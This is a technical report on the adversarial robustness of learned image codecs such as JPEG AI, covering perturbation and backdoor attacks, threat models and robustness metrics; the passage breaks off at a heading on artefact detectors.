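# Adversarial Robustness of Learned Image Codecs, Including JPEG AI

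## How learned image codecs work and why small changes can upset them

An image codec consists of two programs, an encoder that turns a picture into a compact file and a decoder that turns the file back into a picture. Engineers designed every step of the 1992 JPEG format by hand. In a learned codec, neural networks do most of the encoding and decoding, and their internal settings, called weights, come from training on large collections of photographs. On many public tests, learned codecs now need fewer bits than the best hand-designed codecs for the same measured quality. In 2025, the international standards bodies published JPEG AI, the first standard built on learned codecs.

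Someone who knows a neural network's weights can often compute a change to its input that a viewer would barely notice but that makes the output badly wrong. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. It can make an image classifier assign the wrong label. In a learned codec, it can spoil the decoded picture, make the file much larger, or cause errors in a recognition model that works from the decoded picture. A codec's adversarial robustness is how well it withstands such inputs.

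### One picture through the codec

The example here is a photograph of 768 × 512 pixels, the size of the 24 pictures in the Kodak set, a common test set for image compression. Uncompressed, it takes 24 bits per pixel (8 each for red, green and blue), or 1.18 megabytes in total. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026) describes the sequence of steps that most learned codecs share. The sizes in the example are those of JPEG AI, which *An Overview of the JPEG AI Learning-Based Image Coding Standard* (Esenlik, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

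The encoder first passes the picture x through the analysis transform, a neural network f whose layers halve the width and height four times. The output is the latent y = f(x), a grid of 48 × 32 positions with 256 numbers at each, 160 for brightness and 96 for colour. That makes 393,216 numbers, or one per pixel, compared with three per pixel in the original. This is only a threefold reduction, so the rest of the compression has to come from storing each number in fewer bits.

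Next the encoder rounds, ŷ = round(y), and throws the fractions away for good. (The JPEG AI encoder first subtracts a predicted value from each latent value and rounds only the remainder, which leaves smaller numbers.)

A codec saves space by using fewer bits for likely values. The entropy model assigns a probability p to every possible value of every latent number, and storing a value takes about −log₂ p bits, so a value with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and a value with a probability of one in 1,024 takes 10. Most codecs improve these probabilities with a hyperprior, a small second latent (12 × 8 positions for this photograph) that the encoder computes from the first one and adds to the file. The decoder reads the hyperprior first and uses it to estimate how widely the latent values in each part of the picture are likely to spread. Many codecs also have a context model, which uses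 the values already decoded to predict their neighbours. JPEG AI rebuilds the brightness values in four passes, each using the results of the earlier ones. It doesn't use context for colour because its developers judged the gain too small for the extra computation.

These techniques make files smaller. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, a 2017 codec with neither a hyperprior nor a context model needed 68% more bits than the reference codec at equal quality. A 2018 codec with a hyperprior needed 30% more, and another from that year that added a context model needed 11% more. The best design in the comparison, from 2026, needs about 20% fewer bits than the reference.

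Arithmetic coding then packs the values into a single string of bits, whose length is very close to the sum of the bits each value needs. JPEG AI uses a related table-driven method, asymmetric numeral systems, with 32 ready-made probability curves for the remainders. The hyperprior determines which curve applies to each value. If the curve is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a remainder of 0 takes 1.4 bits and a remainder of 4 takes 12. Values beyond the end of the table need an escape code of 4 or 17 further bits. The encoder leaves out values whose predicted spread is very small, which can be up to 80% of them in some pictures. The file therefore stays small only while the latent values fall close to the entropy model's predictions. A perturbation that pushes them into the tails of the curves, or that shifts the hyperprior so that wider curves apply, makes the file larger even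 if the decoded picture still looks fine.

The decoder reverses the arithmetic coding to recover ŷ, then passes it through the synthesis transform, a second network g, to get the reconstruction x̂ = g(ŷ). C(x) usually denotes the whole process, from the original image x to the reconstruction.

### The training loss and the measures of quality

Training adjusts the weights of all these networks together so as to lower a single number, the loss:

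L = R + λ · D

R is the rate, the number of bits that the entropy model's probabilities imply. D is the distortion, some measure of the difference between x and x̂, and λ sets how much weight distortion gets relative to rate. A large λ gives faithful pictures and big files. To compare pictures of different sizes, researchers state the rate in bits per pixel (bpp), the file size in bits divided by the number of pixels. At 0.3 bpp the Kodak photograph takes about 14.7 kilobytes, one eightieth of its raw size. JPEG AI comes with four sets of weights for different trade-offs, and the bpp can differ by a factor of about 20 between the lowest and the highest.

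Rounding makes training difficult because a tiny change in its input doesn't change its output, so there is no signal for which direction to adjust each weight. Developers usually replace rounding with added random noise during training. An attacker trying to work out which direction to adjust each pixel faces the same problem and can use a similar solution.

The commonest measure of distortion is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. Papers mostly report it on a logarithmic scale as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

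PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

for pixel values from 0 to 255. Higher is better, and each halving of the MSE adds 3 dB. PSNR takes no account of where the errors sit or what they look like, so researchers usually report other scores next to it:

- SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two pictures.
- MS-SSIM makes that comparison at several resolutions and combines the results.
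- VMAF, originally a video measure, combines several comparisons with weights learned from viewers' ratings.

For JPEG AI the developers trained on a blend of MSE and MS-SSIM and judged the results on seven measures, VMAF among them.

### JPEG AI

The Joint Photographic Experts Group (JPEG), the committee behind the 1992 format, began the JPEG AI project in January 2019 and called for proposals three years later. It merged two entries, from ByteDance and Huawei, into a common design. It sent the standard for publication at its January 2025 meeting (JPEG, 2025). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) approved the core part that March as T.840.1, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued the same text in September as ISO/IEC 6048-1:2025. The standard has five parts. JPEG's workplan page lists the core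 and file format as published by ISO, and the profiles, reference software and conformance parts as still at ISO's publication stage. The ITU has already issued its versions of the profiles and reference software.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG AI learning-based image coding system* (2025) specifies how a decoder parses the file and rebuilds the picture. The trained weights are an integral part of the standard, available for download because they are too large to print. An attacker can therefore obtain the decoder's networks as easily as a manufacturer can.

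Any encoder conforms to the standard if its files obey the standard's syntax and limits. The reference software contains two analysis transforms, but neither is mandatory. This matters for security because a perturbation enters the codec through the encoder, and a vendor's own encoder may react differently from the one that researchers attacked.

Even the decoder has some freedom. The standard demands bit-exact agreement only up to the end of arithmetic decoding; after that, small deviations are acceptable. One file can also pass through any of three synthesis transforms, subject to restrictions that the encoder may impose. Esenlik and colleagues compared them with VVC Intra, the still-picture mode of the video standard H.266, on the 50 photographs of JPEG AI's own test set:

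| Synthesis transform | Thousand multiply-adds per pixel | Average bit saving, first encoder | Average bit saving, second encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| Base operating point (BOP) | 28 | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| High operating point (HOP) | 215 | 22.1% | 27.0% |

Much of the robustness literature covers only BOP and HOP because it tested drafts of the standard. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024) used versions 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1 of the reference software, whereas the figures in the table come from version 7.0. In the published standard, all the decoders share the multi-pass context model, and HOP differs from the others in its heavier synthesis transform. The paper instead describes the context model as a feature of HOP.

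JPEG's overview of the standard estimates the saving at approximately 30% for the same subjective quality. The averages in the table are a little lower, and the individual results vary widely. With HOP and the second encoder, the saving was 42% by VMAF but under 9% by PSNR-HVS, a version of PSNR weighted for human vision. On the Kodak photographs, BOP saved 13% on average but needed 14.5% more bits than VVC by PSNR-HVS. Several of these authors work for ByteDance and have a stake in the design, though they also reported the unfavorable results. Robustness tests need to choose metrics carefully, because JPEG AI performs much better by some than by others even without an attack.

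Several optional tools surround the core networks. Residual and variance scaling (RVS) adjusts the stored remainders and their predicted spread, and it accounts for 2.2 percentage points of BOP's average saving. Latent scaling before synthesis (LSBS) makes a similar adjustment just before the synthesis transform. Four filters can then adjust the decoded picture. One works on brightness alone, two on colour alone, and one on both, using the correlation between them. Each filter changes the average saving by at most 0.3 percentage points, but the colour filters noticeably improve colour PSNR. A decoder may skip the filters even when the file specifies them.

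So "JPEG AI" can refer to different functions C(x), depending on the version, encoder, decoder and set of tools. A robustness figure measured for one combination may not hold for another.

As of late 2026, the JPEG committee has documented mostly demonstrations and trial implementations of JPEG AI. It showed a decoder for 4K pictures running on a Huawei Mate50 Pro phone and called it a proof of concept. Esenlik and colleagues cite earlier phone trials that took under 20 milliseconds for a 1024 × 1024 picture and about 190 milliseconds for a 4K one. After its January 2026 meeting, JPEG (2026) still listed mobile-ready encoders and decoders among its plans, along with a study of error resilience. Pinheiro, in *JPEG Column*, reports that by July the committee was testing the codec split across three kinds of processor, converting its arithmetic to integers so that different machines produce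 identical pictures, and starting a systematic evaluation against other codecs. Neither meeting report mentions adversarial inputs. Browser support has gone instead to JPEG XL, a related codec designed by hand. Tsai (2026), in *Chrome Supports JPEG XL*, quotes the Chrome team's announcement that Chrome decodes it from version 155.

### Perturbations, budgets and PGD

An attacked picture can be written as x' = x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the perturbation. The size of δ must be limited, because anyone can ruin a picture by painting over it. This limit, the perturbation budget ε, is most often a cap on the change to any single pixel value, written as a fraction of the brightness range, such as 8/255. *NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's general problem as finding the x' within the budget that maximises an objective L(x, x', C(x), C(x')). The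 objective might be the distance between the two reconstructions or, for an attack on file size, the bpp of x'.

A budget of this kind sets a minimum PSNR. If every pixel value moves by exactly 8, the MSE between x and x' is 64 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 64), or about 30 dB. Each doubling of the budget lowers this minimum by about 6 dB, so it is about 42 dB at 2/255, 36 dB at 4/255 and 24 dB at 16/255. Two attacks with the same budget can still change the picture by quite different amounts. With a budget of 8/255, a perturbation whose values are spread evenly between −8 and 8 has a PSNR of nearly 35 dB, and one that uses the full budget on only a tenth of the pixel values has a PSNR of about 40 dB. A 30 dB change is visible in a smooth sky but hard to spot in foliage.

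The standard way to search for a good δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random δ inside the budget and repeats one update:

δ ← clip₋ε,₊ε ( δ + α · sign(∇L) )

The sign of the gradient ∇L at each pixel value shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the objective. PGD uses only this sign. It moves every pixel value by the same small step α in the direction that helps the attack, then clips any change that exceeds the budget. Implementations also keep x + δ within the valid brightness range. An older attack, I-FGSM, uses the same signed steps without the random start. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the codec, and a run may take from a handful of steps to several hundred.

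### Where the near-copy breaks

The original JPEG format gives such an attack little to work with. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which replaces the 64 pixel values of a block with 64 weighted sums of them. The weights are the same for every block of every picture. Because the transform is linear, the transform of x + δ is the transform of x plus the transform of δ, and because it amounts to a rotation, the δ part keeps its length exactly. Rounding then moves each coefficient by at most half a quantisation step. For a grey picture it follows that

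‖C(x') − C(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + the rounding errors of both pictures.

The decoder cannot amplify a faint perturbation beyond what rounding allows, and a change inside one block stays inside that block.

A learned transform comes with no such bound. Its layers are nonlinear, so the effect of δ depends on the picture. For a small δ, ignoring rounding, the reconstruction changes by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the codec at x. J is the identity matrix for every picture in JPEG, but in a learned codec it varies from picture to picture, and training restrains it only indirectly. The training loss is an average over photographs, and it rewards C(x) ≈ x for those photographs and pictures much like them. It has no term for how the codec responds when x changes in a direction in which photographs rarely differ, such as a faint, finely tuned pattern of noise. In a few of those directions,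 J may make δ many times larger. The damage can also spread, because each latent value depends on a wide patch of pixels and each hyperprior value depends on a wider one.

A codec is in one respect harder to attack than a classifier. A classifier maps many images to a few labels, and the border between two labels often runs close to any given image, so a small change can switch the label. A working codec C returns nearly the same image it receives. If C(x) ≈ x and C(x + δ) ≈ x + δ, the two reconstructions differ by only about δ, which is the change the attacker already made. To do more damage, the attacker must find an input that the codec fails to reproduce closely.

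*Control Your View* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by writing the codec as f(x) = x + η, where η is the reconstruction error. It divides all possible inputs into an identity region, where η stays small, and an amplification region, where it does not. According to its analysis, the identity region is wide and the amplification region is narrow. Ordinary photographs mostly lie in the identity region, so an attack must first move the input into the amplification region. The gradient is a poor guide for this because, as long as the codec copies its input, the gradient only indicates that moving the input towards the attack's goal would move the output towards it too.

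They observed this when they used PGD with a budget of 0.08 (about 20/255) to try to make a recent codec called LALIC decode one photograph as an entirely different one. With the largest of three step sizes, the perturbation after 17 steps pointed largely the same way as the difference between the two photographs, clipped to the budget. The cosine similarity was 0.82, and it was still 0.78 at step 93. This perturbation lays a faint ghost of the target over the source, and a codec that is working properly keeps it faint. Making a codec decode a different photograph is a very demanding goal. Merely spoiling a picture is easier because any large η will do, but the attack still has to find a place where η is large.

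JPEG AI can also fail on images that no attacker has altered. Bychkov and colleagues show a photograph from the Open Images collection that it reconstructs with severe artefacts, and they note that some failures of this sort resemble adversarial examples. The developers found a milder case while building the standard. The rule for leaving out low-spread values could cause visible artefacts in rare pictures, so they added a switch that lets the encoder override the rule block by block.

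## Deciding what the attacker knows and can change

A robustness result holds for one kind of attacker, so before computing any perturbation, a tester has to decide what the attacker wants, which part of the system the attacker can change and how much the attacker knows about the rest. Lu and colleagues point out that attack objectives and budgets vary so much between studies that their results are difficult to compare directly.

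### Aims and points of access

The attacks in the literature have five aims:

- Spoil the picture. Any severe damage to the reconstruction will do.
- Inflate the file. The decoded picture may look normal, but it costs more to store and send.
- Produce a chosen picture. The input looks like one photograph and decodes as something else.
- Share a bitstream. Two visibly different pictures compress to exactly the same file, so the file no longer identifies the picture.
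- Mislead a downstream model. A person sees nothing wrong with the reconstruction, but a classifier or detector misreads it.

A codec that withstands attacks on one target may fail against attacks on another. Bychkov and colleagues found that the MBT-2018 family, a group of older codecs with context models, resisted attacks on the reconstruction well but was the most vulnerable to attacks on file size.

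Most studies let the attacker change only the input image. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (Liang, Pun and Lin, 2026) explicitly assumes that a trusted party compresses, stores and transmits the image, and that nobody tampers with the data on the way.

An attacker who can modify the bitstream has a much easier job, because no careful optimisation is needed. Arithmetic decoding depends on everything before the current position, so a single flipped bit can garble the rest of the string, and a context model can spread the error further. The usual remedy is a digital signature on the file, which works the same way for a learned codec as for any other format.

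An attacker who supplies the encoder can also build a fault into its trained weights and trigger it later with a suitable image. This attack requires different tests, which the report covers after the evidence on input perturbations.

### How much knowledge to assume

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including any defence, and can compute gradients through it. A gray-box attacker knows the codec but not the defence. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the output. An attacker who can't do that either can compute a perturbation on a similar codec, called a surrogate, and hope that the perturbation transfers to the target.

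The argument for white-box testing is strong for a standard. Liang, Pun and Lin appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A codec has no key, and JPEG AI's decoder weights and reference encoders are public.

The Russian group behind both JPEG AI robustness studies gives more practical reasons for using white-box attacks. Kovalev and colleagues argue that compression itself removes some adversarial noise, so a tester would learn little from weak black-box attacks, and that such attacks need far more computation. Bychkov and colleagues add that they knew of no black-box attacks designed for learned codecs, apart from transfer attacks. Their benchmark took about 25,000 GPU-hours even though it used mainly white-box attacks. These are good reasons for a laboratory, but they don't show that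 real attackers have white-box access.

A codec that survives a well-run white-box attack should also survive weaker attackers with the same aim and budget, whereas surviving a weak attack is little evidence that it would withstand a stronger one.

The attacker may know a different codec from the one in use, since a vendor can keep its own JPEG AI encoder secret. Settings also vary from picture to picture. Lu and colleagues describe how a JPEG AI encoder can match a target bitrate by first picking a model near that rate, then encoding the picture repeatedly with finer adjustments. A perturbation could change which settings this search selects. An attack meant to inflate the file might then leave its size normal but make the picture worse, because the encoder would lower the quality to stay on target.

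Later versions may differ again. Lu and colleagues see an unresolved tension between learned models that keep improving and a standard whose decoders have to stay stable for years.

Kovalev and colleagues computed their perturbations against JPEG AI's core networks without the optional tools, partly to simplify the gradients and partly to avoid fitting the attack to one configuration. They measured the damage on both the core and the full codec with its default tools. The full-codec results therefore describe an attacker who has the core networks but ignores the rest of the pipeline, and who is weaker than a true white-box attacker.

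### What weaker attackers have achieved

The March 2026 version of NIC-RobustBench includes two query attacks that Bychkov and colleagues adapted from image classification. NES (natural evolution strategies) tries many small random changes and estimates the gradient from the resulting scores. Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that improve the attack. The researchers tuned both much as they had tuned the white-box attacks and allowed 10,000 queries per image, but both did negligible damage.

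The number of pixels probably explains some of this. A Kodak photograph has 1.18 million pixel values, so 10,000 queries amount to one for every 118 values. The codec's tendency to reproduce its input may also contribute, because it leaves little information in the scores to guide the search.

Codecs may still be vulnerable to black-box attackers, because the comparison covers only the objective of increasing the difference between the attacked picture and its own reconstruction. Query attacks on file size could behave differently, since a user can often read the exact size of the returned file. An attacker could also start the search from a perturbation computed on a surrogate, which neither method does. Bychkov and colleagues call an efficient query attack an open problem.

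Transfer works better. To measure it, the same researchers computed perturbations on one codec and fed them to another, with several bitrates of each codec in the comparison. They arranged the results as a matrix, with a column for each source codec and a row for each target, and averaged two sets of attack parameters. The score in each cell is

ΔPSNR = PSNR(x, x') − PSNR(C(x), C(x')),

where C is the target codec. It is positive when the target enlarges a perturbation that somebody computed for a different codec.

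Perturbations transferred strongly between bitrates of the same codec, such as CDC, which reconstructs pictures with a diffusion model. Those computed at lower bitrates consistently stayed effective at higher ones. Some transfer also occurred between different designs, but it depended heavily on their architectures. Bychkov and colleagues use JPEG AI to illustrate transfer from a less stable codec to a more stable one.

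Kovalev and colleagues ran a similar experiment on JPEG AI versions 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1, using all their attack objectives and again averaging two sets of parameters. Their score compares the damage on the two codecs directly:

VMAF(C(x), C(x')) − VMAF(C'(x), C'(x')),

where C is now the source codec and C' the target. Suppose that the source's two reconstructions have a VMAF similarity of 60 and the target's have 75. The score is −15, which means that the target suffered less. A score of zero means equal damage, but it doesn't show how much. Two codecs that both fall to 40 score zero, and so do two that both stay at 95. Anyone reading such a matrix needs the damage on the source codec next to it.

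Kovalev and colleagues report that perturbations transfer well between the bitrates of each version, again mostly from lower to higher, and to some extent between versions. One likely reason for this direction is that low-bitrate models blur fine detail. A perturbation that still works after blurring probably doesn't rely on fine detail, and a higher-bitrate model will preserve it. A tester who doesn't know which bitrate a product uses should therefore include perturbations computed on the lowest one.

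The paper warns that attacks may carry over to new and possibly proprietary versions of JPEG AI, and it recommends testing before release. Its evidence supports this concern for successive releases of the reference software, but those releases come from one project and share much of their design. An encoder that a vendor trained separately for the same decoder could be harder to attack, and neither transfer experiment included one.

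### Encoders with a hidden fault

A backdoored codec works normally except on pictures that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger. The hard part is changing the weights, which the attacker does beforehand. A small program can then add the trigger to any picture, without the step-by-step optimisation that PGD needs for each one.

Attackers often plant backdoors in classifiers by poisoning the training data, adding a trigger to some pictures and giving them false labels. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* that this is hard to do to a codec, because the correct output for each training picture is the picture itself, so there is no separate label to falsify. Their attacker instead has a trained codec, but not its original training data, and changes the weights directly by retraining only the encoder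 on public pictures, leaving the decoder and entropy model unchanged.

To add the trigger, their program cuts the picture into patches and applies the discrete cosine transform to each, as JPEG does. It then adds a learned pattern, whose strength depends on the picture, to the resulting frequencies and transforms the patches back. The researchers held the average squared change to about 0.005² on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a typical change of 1.3 levels out of 255 and a PSNR of about 46 dB. This is far fainter than a perturbation that uses a full 8/255 budget.

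The encoder and the trigger learn together. For the attack on file size, training lowers

R(x) + λ · max(D(x), D(x')) − β · R(x'),

where x' is the picture with the trigger. The first two terms keep clean pictures small and both reconstructions faithful. The last term rewards the encoder for spending bits on the triggered picture. For the attack on quality, a similar loss rewards a bad reconstruction of the triggered picture while holding its file size down.

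Yu and colleagues put four triggers into a single encoder for a 2020 codec and tested two of them on the Kodak photographs:

| Encoder and input | PSNR (dB) | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder, clean picture | 31.08 | 0.275 |
| Backdoored encoder, clean picture | 30.85 | 0.260 |
| Backdoored encoder, file-size trigger | 31.09 | 9.053 |
| Backdoored encoder, quality trigger | 5.02 | 0.224 |

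The file-size trigger made files about 35 times larger without harming the picture. The other two triggers targeted a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. One made the model label 78% of car pixels as road, and the other made it label 95% of vegetation pixels as buildings.

Blurring the input reduces the damage from a trigger, but an attacker can overcome the blur by making the trigger stronger. In a test on a 2018 codec, the quality trigger cut PSNR to 3.5 dB. A slight blur before encoding raised it to 20.8 dB, but lowered PSNR on clean pictures by about 2 dB. Making the trigger three times stronger cut PSNR to 4.1 dB despite the blur.

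The follow-up by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, chooses frequencies that blurring, added noise and JPEG compression disturb least, and adds a stage that trains the encoder on triggered pictures processed in such ways. It covers five codecs. Averaged over each codec's quality levels, the file-size trigger produced between 6 and 44 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for an uncompressed picture.

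Neither paper tested JPEG AI, but it leaves the choice of encoder open, which could allow a similar attack. Quality tests on clean pictures are unlikely to expose a backdoor that changes the results by only a quarter of a decibel. Comparing the encoder's weights with a trusted copy is a better check. This is easy for the reference encoder, but outsiders have no trusted copy of a vendor's secret encoder.

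### Two cases: an upload service and a camera

A photo-sharing service might compress its users' pictures with a learned codec. A user chooses every pixel of an upload but can't change the encoder or the stored file, as Liang, Pun and Lin assume. If the service runs a published encoder, the tester should assume a white-box attacker. If it runs its own encoder, outsiders can still compute perturbations on the reference encoder at several bitrates, upload them and download the results. In that case, the test should include both a transfer attack and a query attack limited to the number of uploads the service would tolerate. If the service resizes pictures before compressing them, a white-box attack has to account for the resizing.

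The budget, or how much an attacker may change the image, depends on the attacker's aim. A user who wants to run up storage costs has no reason to hide the change and can upload pure noise, so the service needs a cap on file size whichever codec it uses. A tight budget makes sense if someone inspects the upload before compression. For example, a moderator might approve a harmless picture that then decodes into a different one. The budget should then be the largest change the moderator would overlook.

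If an app on the user's phone does the encoding, the user also controls the encoder and can send any file without needing a perturbation. The service has to check the decoded picture instead.

An outsider has much less control over the input when a camera compresses its own pictures and sends them to an object detector. The outsider usually can't alter individual pixels between the sensor and the encoder. They can put a printed pattern or a light in front of the lens, but distance, angle, focus and sensor noise will change how it appears in the image. None of the experiments above tested a pattern in a real scene. A pixel-level white-box test is still useful as a severe case, though it probably overstates what an outsider could do. It becomes realistic if the attacker can feed digital pictures into the system before compression.

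The attack should target the detector's output, using gradients computed through both the codec and the detector. Liang and colleagues attacked classifiers with perturbations that left the answer correct before compression but made it wrong afterwards. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 40 steps of PGD, they reduced average accuracy across five undefended codecs to 0.4%. The tester should also try a surrogate detector, because the camera's owner may keep the real one private even if the codec is public.

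The assessment should also cover the camera's maker and anyone who can replace its firmware. A backdoored encoder could pass every ordinary quality check and still make the detector miss a car carrying the trigger pattern. The street-scene results make this plausible, but Yu and colleagues added their triggers digitally, and a pattern that faint might not survive being printed and photographed. The buyer of a closed camera can't inspect the encoder's weights, so they have to rely on the supplier or on signed firmware.

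## Measuring the damage an attack does

An attack on a classifier has a clear test of success: the label changes or it doesn't, and the attacker looks for the smallest change that flips it. Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, start from that definition but need a different one for codecs. A codec's output differs a little from its input even without an attack, and almost any change to the input changes the output somewhat. Their attacker tries to drive the two reconstructions apart within the budget, so success becomes a matter of degree, and the tester has to choose a measure. (Attacks that make two pictures share one file are an exception, since the files either match or don't.)

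### The Δ and δ scores

An attack on one photograph gives the tester four pictures: the original x, the attacked version x', and the reconstructions C(x) and C(x'). Five of the six possible pairs are useful to compare. The PSNR values here are invented for illustration.

| Pair | What the comparison measures | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| x and x' | Size of the perturbation | 40 dB |
| C(x) and C(x') | How far the attack moved the output | 25 dB |
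| x and C(x) | Ordinary compression loss | 34 dB |
| x' and C(x') | Loss when the codec compresses the attacked picture | 24 dB |
| x and C(x') | Total damage, perturbation included | 22.7 to 25.5 dB |

(The other values confine the last one to that range.)

Two scores summarise the first four rows. The first, Δ, extends the ΔPSNR of the transfer experiments to any full-reference metric FR, meaning any score of how alike two pictures are. The second, δ, compares how faithfully the codec reproduces the clean and the attacked input:

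Δ = FR(x, x') − FR(C(x), C(x'))

δ = FR(x, C(x)) − FR(x', C(x'))

In the example, Δ is 40 − 25 = 15 dB, so the codec has enlarged the perturbation's mean squared error about 32 times. The δ score is 34 − 24 = 10 dB, so the codec's error on the attacked picture is ten times its error on the clean one. For metrics where lower is better, such as MSE, the signs reverse.

Chen and Ma proposed the PSNR version of Δ and compared it with an older measure, the vulnerability index, which divides the first PSNR by the second. Suppose a codec always multiplies the squared error by 32. Then Δ is 15 dB at any attack strength, but the index is 1.4 for a perturbation at 50 dB, 1.6 at 40 dB and 2 at 30 dB, because it depends on the strength of the attack as well as the weakness of the codec. Real learned codecs don't amplify error so evenly, but Chen and Ma found Δ steadier than the index for them too.

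The two scores can lead to opposite conclusions. If a codec removes a noisy perturbation completely, C(x') equals C(x), and its robustness is perfect by Δ. But C(x') lacks the noise in x', so the codec has reproduced its input less faithfully. If the clean fidelity is 34 dB and the noise is at 30 dB, δ is about 5.5 dB.

Something close to this happens in practice. Bychkov and colleagues attacked the highest-bitrate version of a 2018 hyperprior codec to maximise the distance between x' and C(x'). On average, ΔPSNR was −1.7 dB and δPSNR was 5.1 dB. The reconstructions were more alike than the inputs, yet the codec copied the attacked inputs much less faithfully than the clean ones. δ matters for an archive that must preserve whatever it receives. For someone who wants a picture of the original scene, losing the noise does no harm, and it is more useful to compare x with C(x').

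Across the benchmark, the rank correlation between Δ and δ is highest, at 0.783, when VMAF is the metric. A value of 1 would mean that both scores ranked the results identically. Bychkov and colleagues find mostly the same codecs at the top and bottom of both rankings, but they take the lower correlations for other metrics as a sign that the two scores capture different aspects of robustness.

A bad codec can also do well on both scores. A codec that decoded every picture to flat grey would have the best possible Δ and a δ near zero. A robustness score should therefore appear with the codec's fidelity and bitrate on clean images.

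### One symbol, two formulas

The literature doesn't use these symbols consistently. Kovalev and colleagues define Δ as FR(x, C(x)) − FR(x', C(x')), which Bychkov and colleagues call δ. The two papers share several authors, and both credit their version of Δ to Chen and Ma. Chen and Ma define ΔPSNR as the PSNR between the two inputs minus the PSNR between the two reconstructions, which matches the Δ of Bychkov and colleagues. This report keeps that convention.

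It is unclear which formula produced the earlier results, so a reader can't simply relabel them. Kovalev and colleagues describe the score as covering both an attack's effectiveness and its visibility, but their printed formula never compares x with x'. They also report that ΔPSNR, ΔSSIM and ΔMS-SSIM generally fell under attacks that maximise the distance between x' and C(x'). Under the printed formula these scores should rise, because such attacks lower FR(x', C(x')). In the later benchmark, the same objective gives most codecs a negative ΔSSIM and a positive δSSIM. The 2024 figures may therefore follow Chen and Ma's definition, and anyone reusing them should check the code first.

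### Large scores without visible damage

PSNR is logarithmic, so Δ depends on the ratio of the two errors and can be large even when both are tiny. If the two inputs are at 70 dB and the two reconstructions at 55 dB, Δ is 15 dB, just as before. But the reconstructions now typically differ by less than half a brightness level out of 255, which nobody would see.

Rounding makes such cases easy to produce. If a latent value is just below a rounding threshold, a tiny perturbation can move it up a whole step, which the decoder turns into a change of fixed size. The closer the value is to the threshold, the smaller the perturbation needed. The PSNR between the inputs can therefore keep rising while the output changes just as much, so Δ has no upper limit. Hand-designed codecs also round their values and share this property. Many of these perturbations would vanish if the tester saved x' as an ordinary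 8-bit image before compressing it.

MADC, one of the attacks in the benchmark, is designed to raise the damage while holding a chosen measure of the input change steady. Its plain version has the highest ΔPSNR of the nine attack variants on all 47 codec versions, from 12.9 to 35.7 dB, but its ΔSSIM is 0.010 or less on 43 of them. On the lowest-bitrate BOP version of JPEG AI, for example, ΔPSNR is 22.0 dB and ΔSSIM is 0.004. ΔSSIM is probably near zero because both pairs of pictures look almost identical. It could also be near zero if both pairs differed badly and equally, but it is hard to see why that would happen so consistently.

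The plain MADC column can distort an average. For the lowest-bitrate HOP version of JPEG AI, the mean ΔPSNR is −0.4 dB across the other eight variants, which means slight suppression, but +2.1 dB when plain MADC is included. The benchmark's summary table gives +3.3 dB, evidently because it weights the attacks differently.

Reporting absolute values is the simplest protection. Chen and Ma fixed the PSNR between the original and attacked inputs at 40 dB for their main tests, so a ΔPSNR of 15 dB always meant a PSNR of 25 dB between the two reconstructions. *T-MLA* (2025), which presents an attack designed to leave the input visually clean, also reports the absolute PSNR of the reconstructions.

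### Which metric to trust

The choice of metric can reverse a result. Bychkov and colleagues give these averages for JPEG AI's HOP at the two ends of its bitrate range, again for attacks that maximise the distance between x' and C(x'):

| HOP version | ΔSSIM | ΔVMAF | δSSIM | δVMAF | δPSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bitrate | −0.099 | 16.9 | 0.185 | 2.51 | 2.3 dB |
| Highest bitrate | 0.071 | 1.4 | 0.302 | 1.16 | 10.3 dB |

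The highest-bitrate version is damaged more than the lowest-bitrate one as measured by SSIM and PSNR, but less as measured by VMAF. The highest-bitrate version has the second-best ΔVMAF of all 47 codec versions and the second-worst δSSIM. Colour may be one reason, because standard VMAF measures only brightness, so a codec that preserved shapes but distorted colours could still score well on it.

Comparisons with human judgement give some guidance, at least for unattacked pictures. In *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025) compressed five photographs with JPEG AI at ten bitrates each. They collected 96,200 responses from 459 people, who judged which of two compressed versions differed more from the original. In part of the test, they magnified the pictures, doubled the errors and made the compressed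 version flicker against the original to make faint damage easier to see. They used the responses to place every picture on a scale of just noticeable differences, then checked 15 metrics against that scale.

Across 300 pictures from JPEG AI and five hand-designed codecs, PSNR measured on brightness alone had the lowest correlation with the viewers' ranking (0.816), and CVVDP, a newer metric, had the highest (0.961). On the JPEG AI pictures alone, CVVDP's correlation fell to 0.843. The highest there was 0.963, for VMAF-neg, a variant of VMAF that doesn't raise the score for sharpening and similar enhancement. Ordinary VMAF, which both JPEG AI robustness studies use, reached 0.899. Most metrics also scored JPEG AI's pictures too high compared with those of the older codecs.

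These results make VMAF-neg a sensible addition to a robustness test. However, they rest on five photographs with faint damage, and attacks can cause far worse damage. The viewers also compared each picture with its original, whereas the second term of Δ compares two decoded pictures, so a metric that works for the first comparison may not work for the second.

### Artefact detectors

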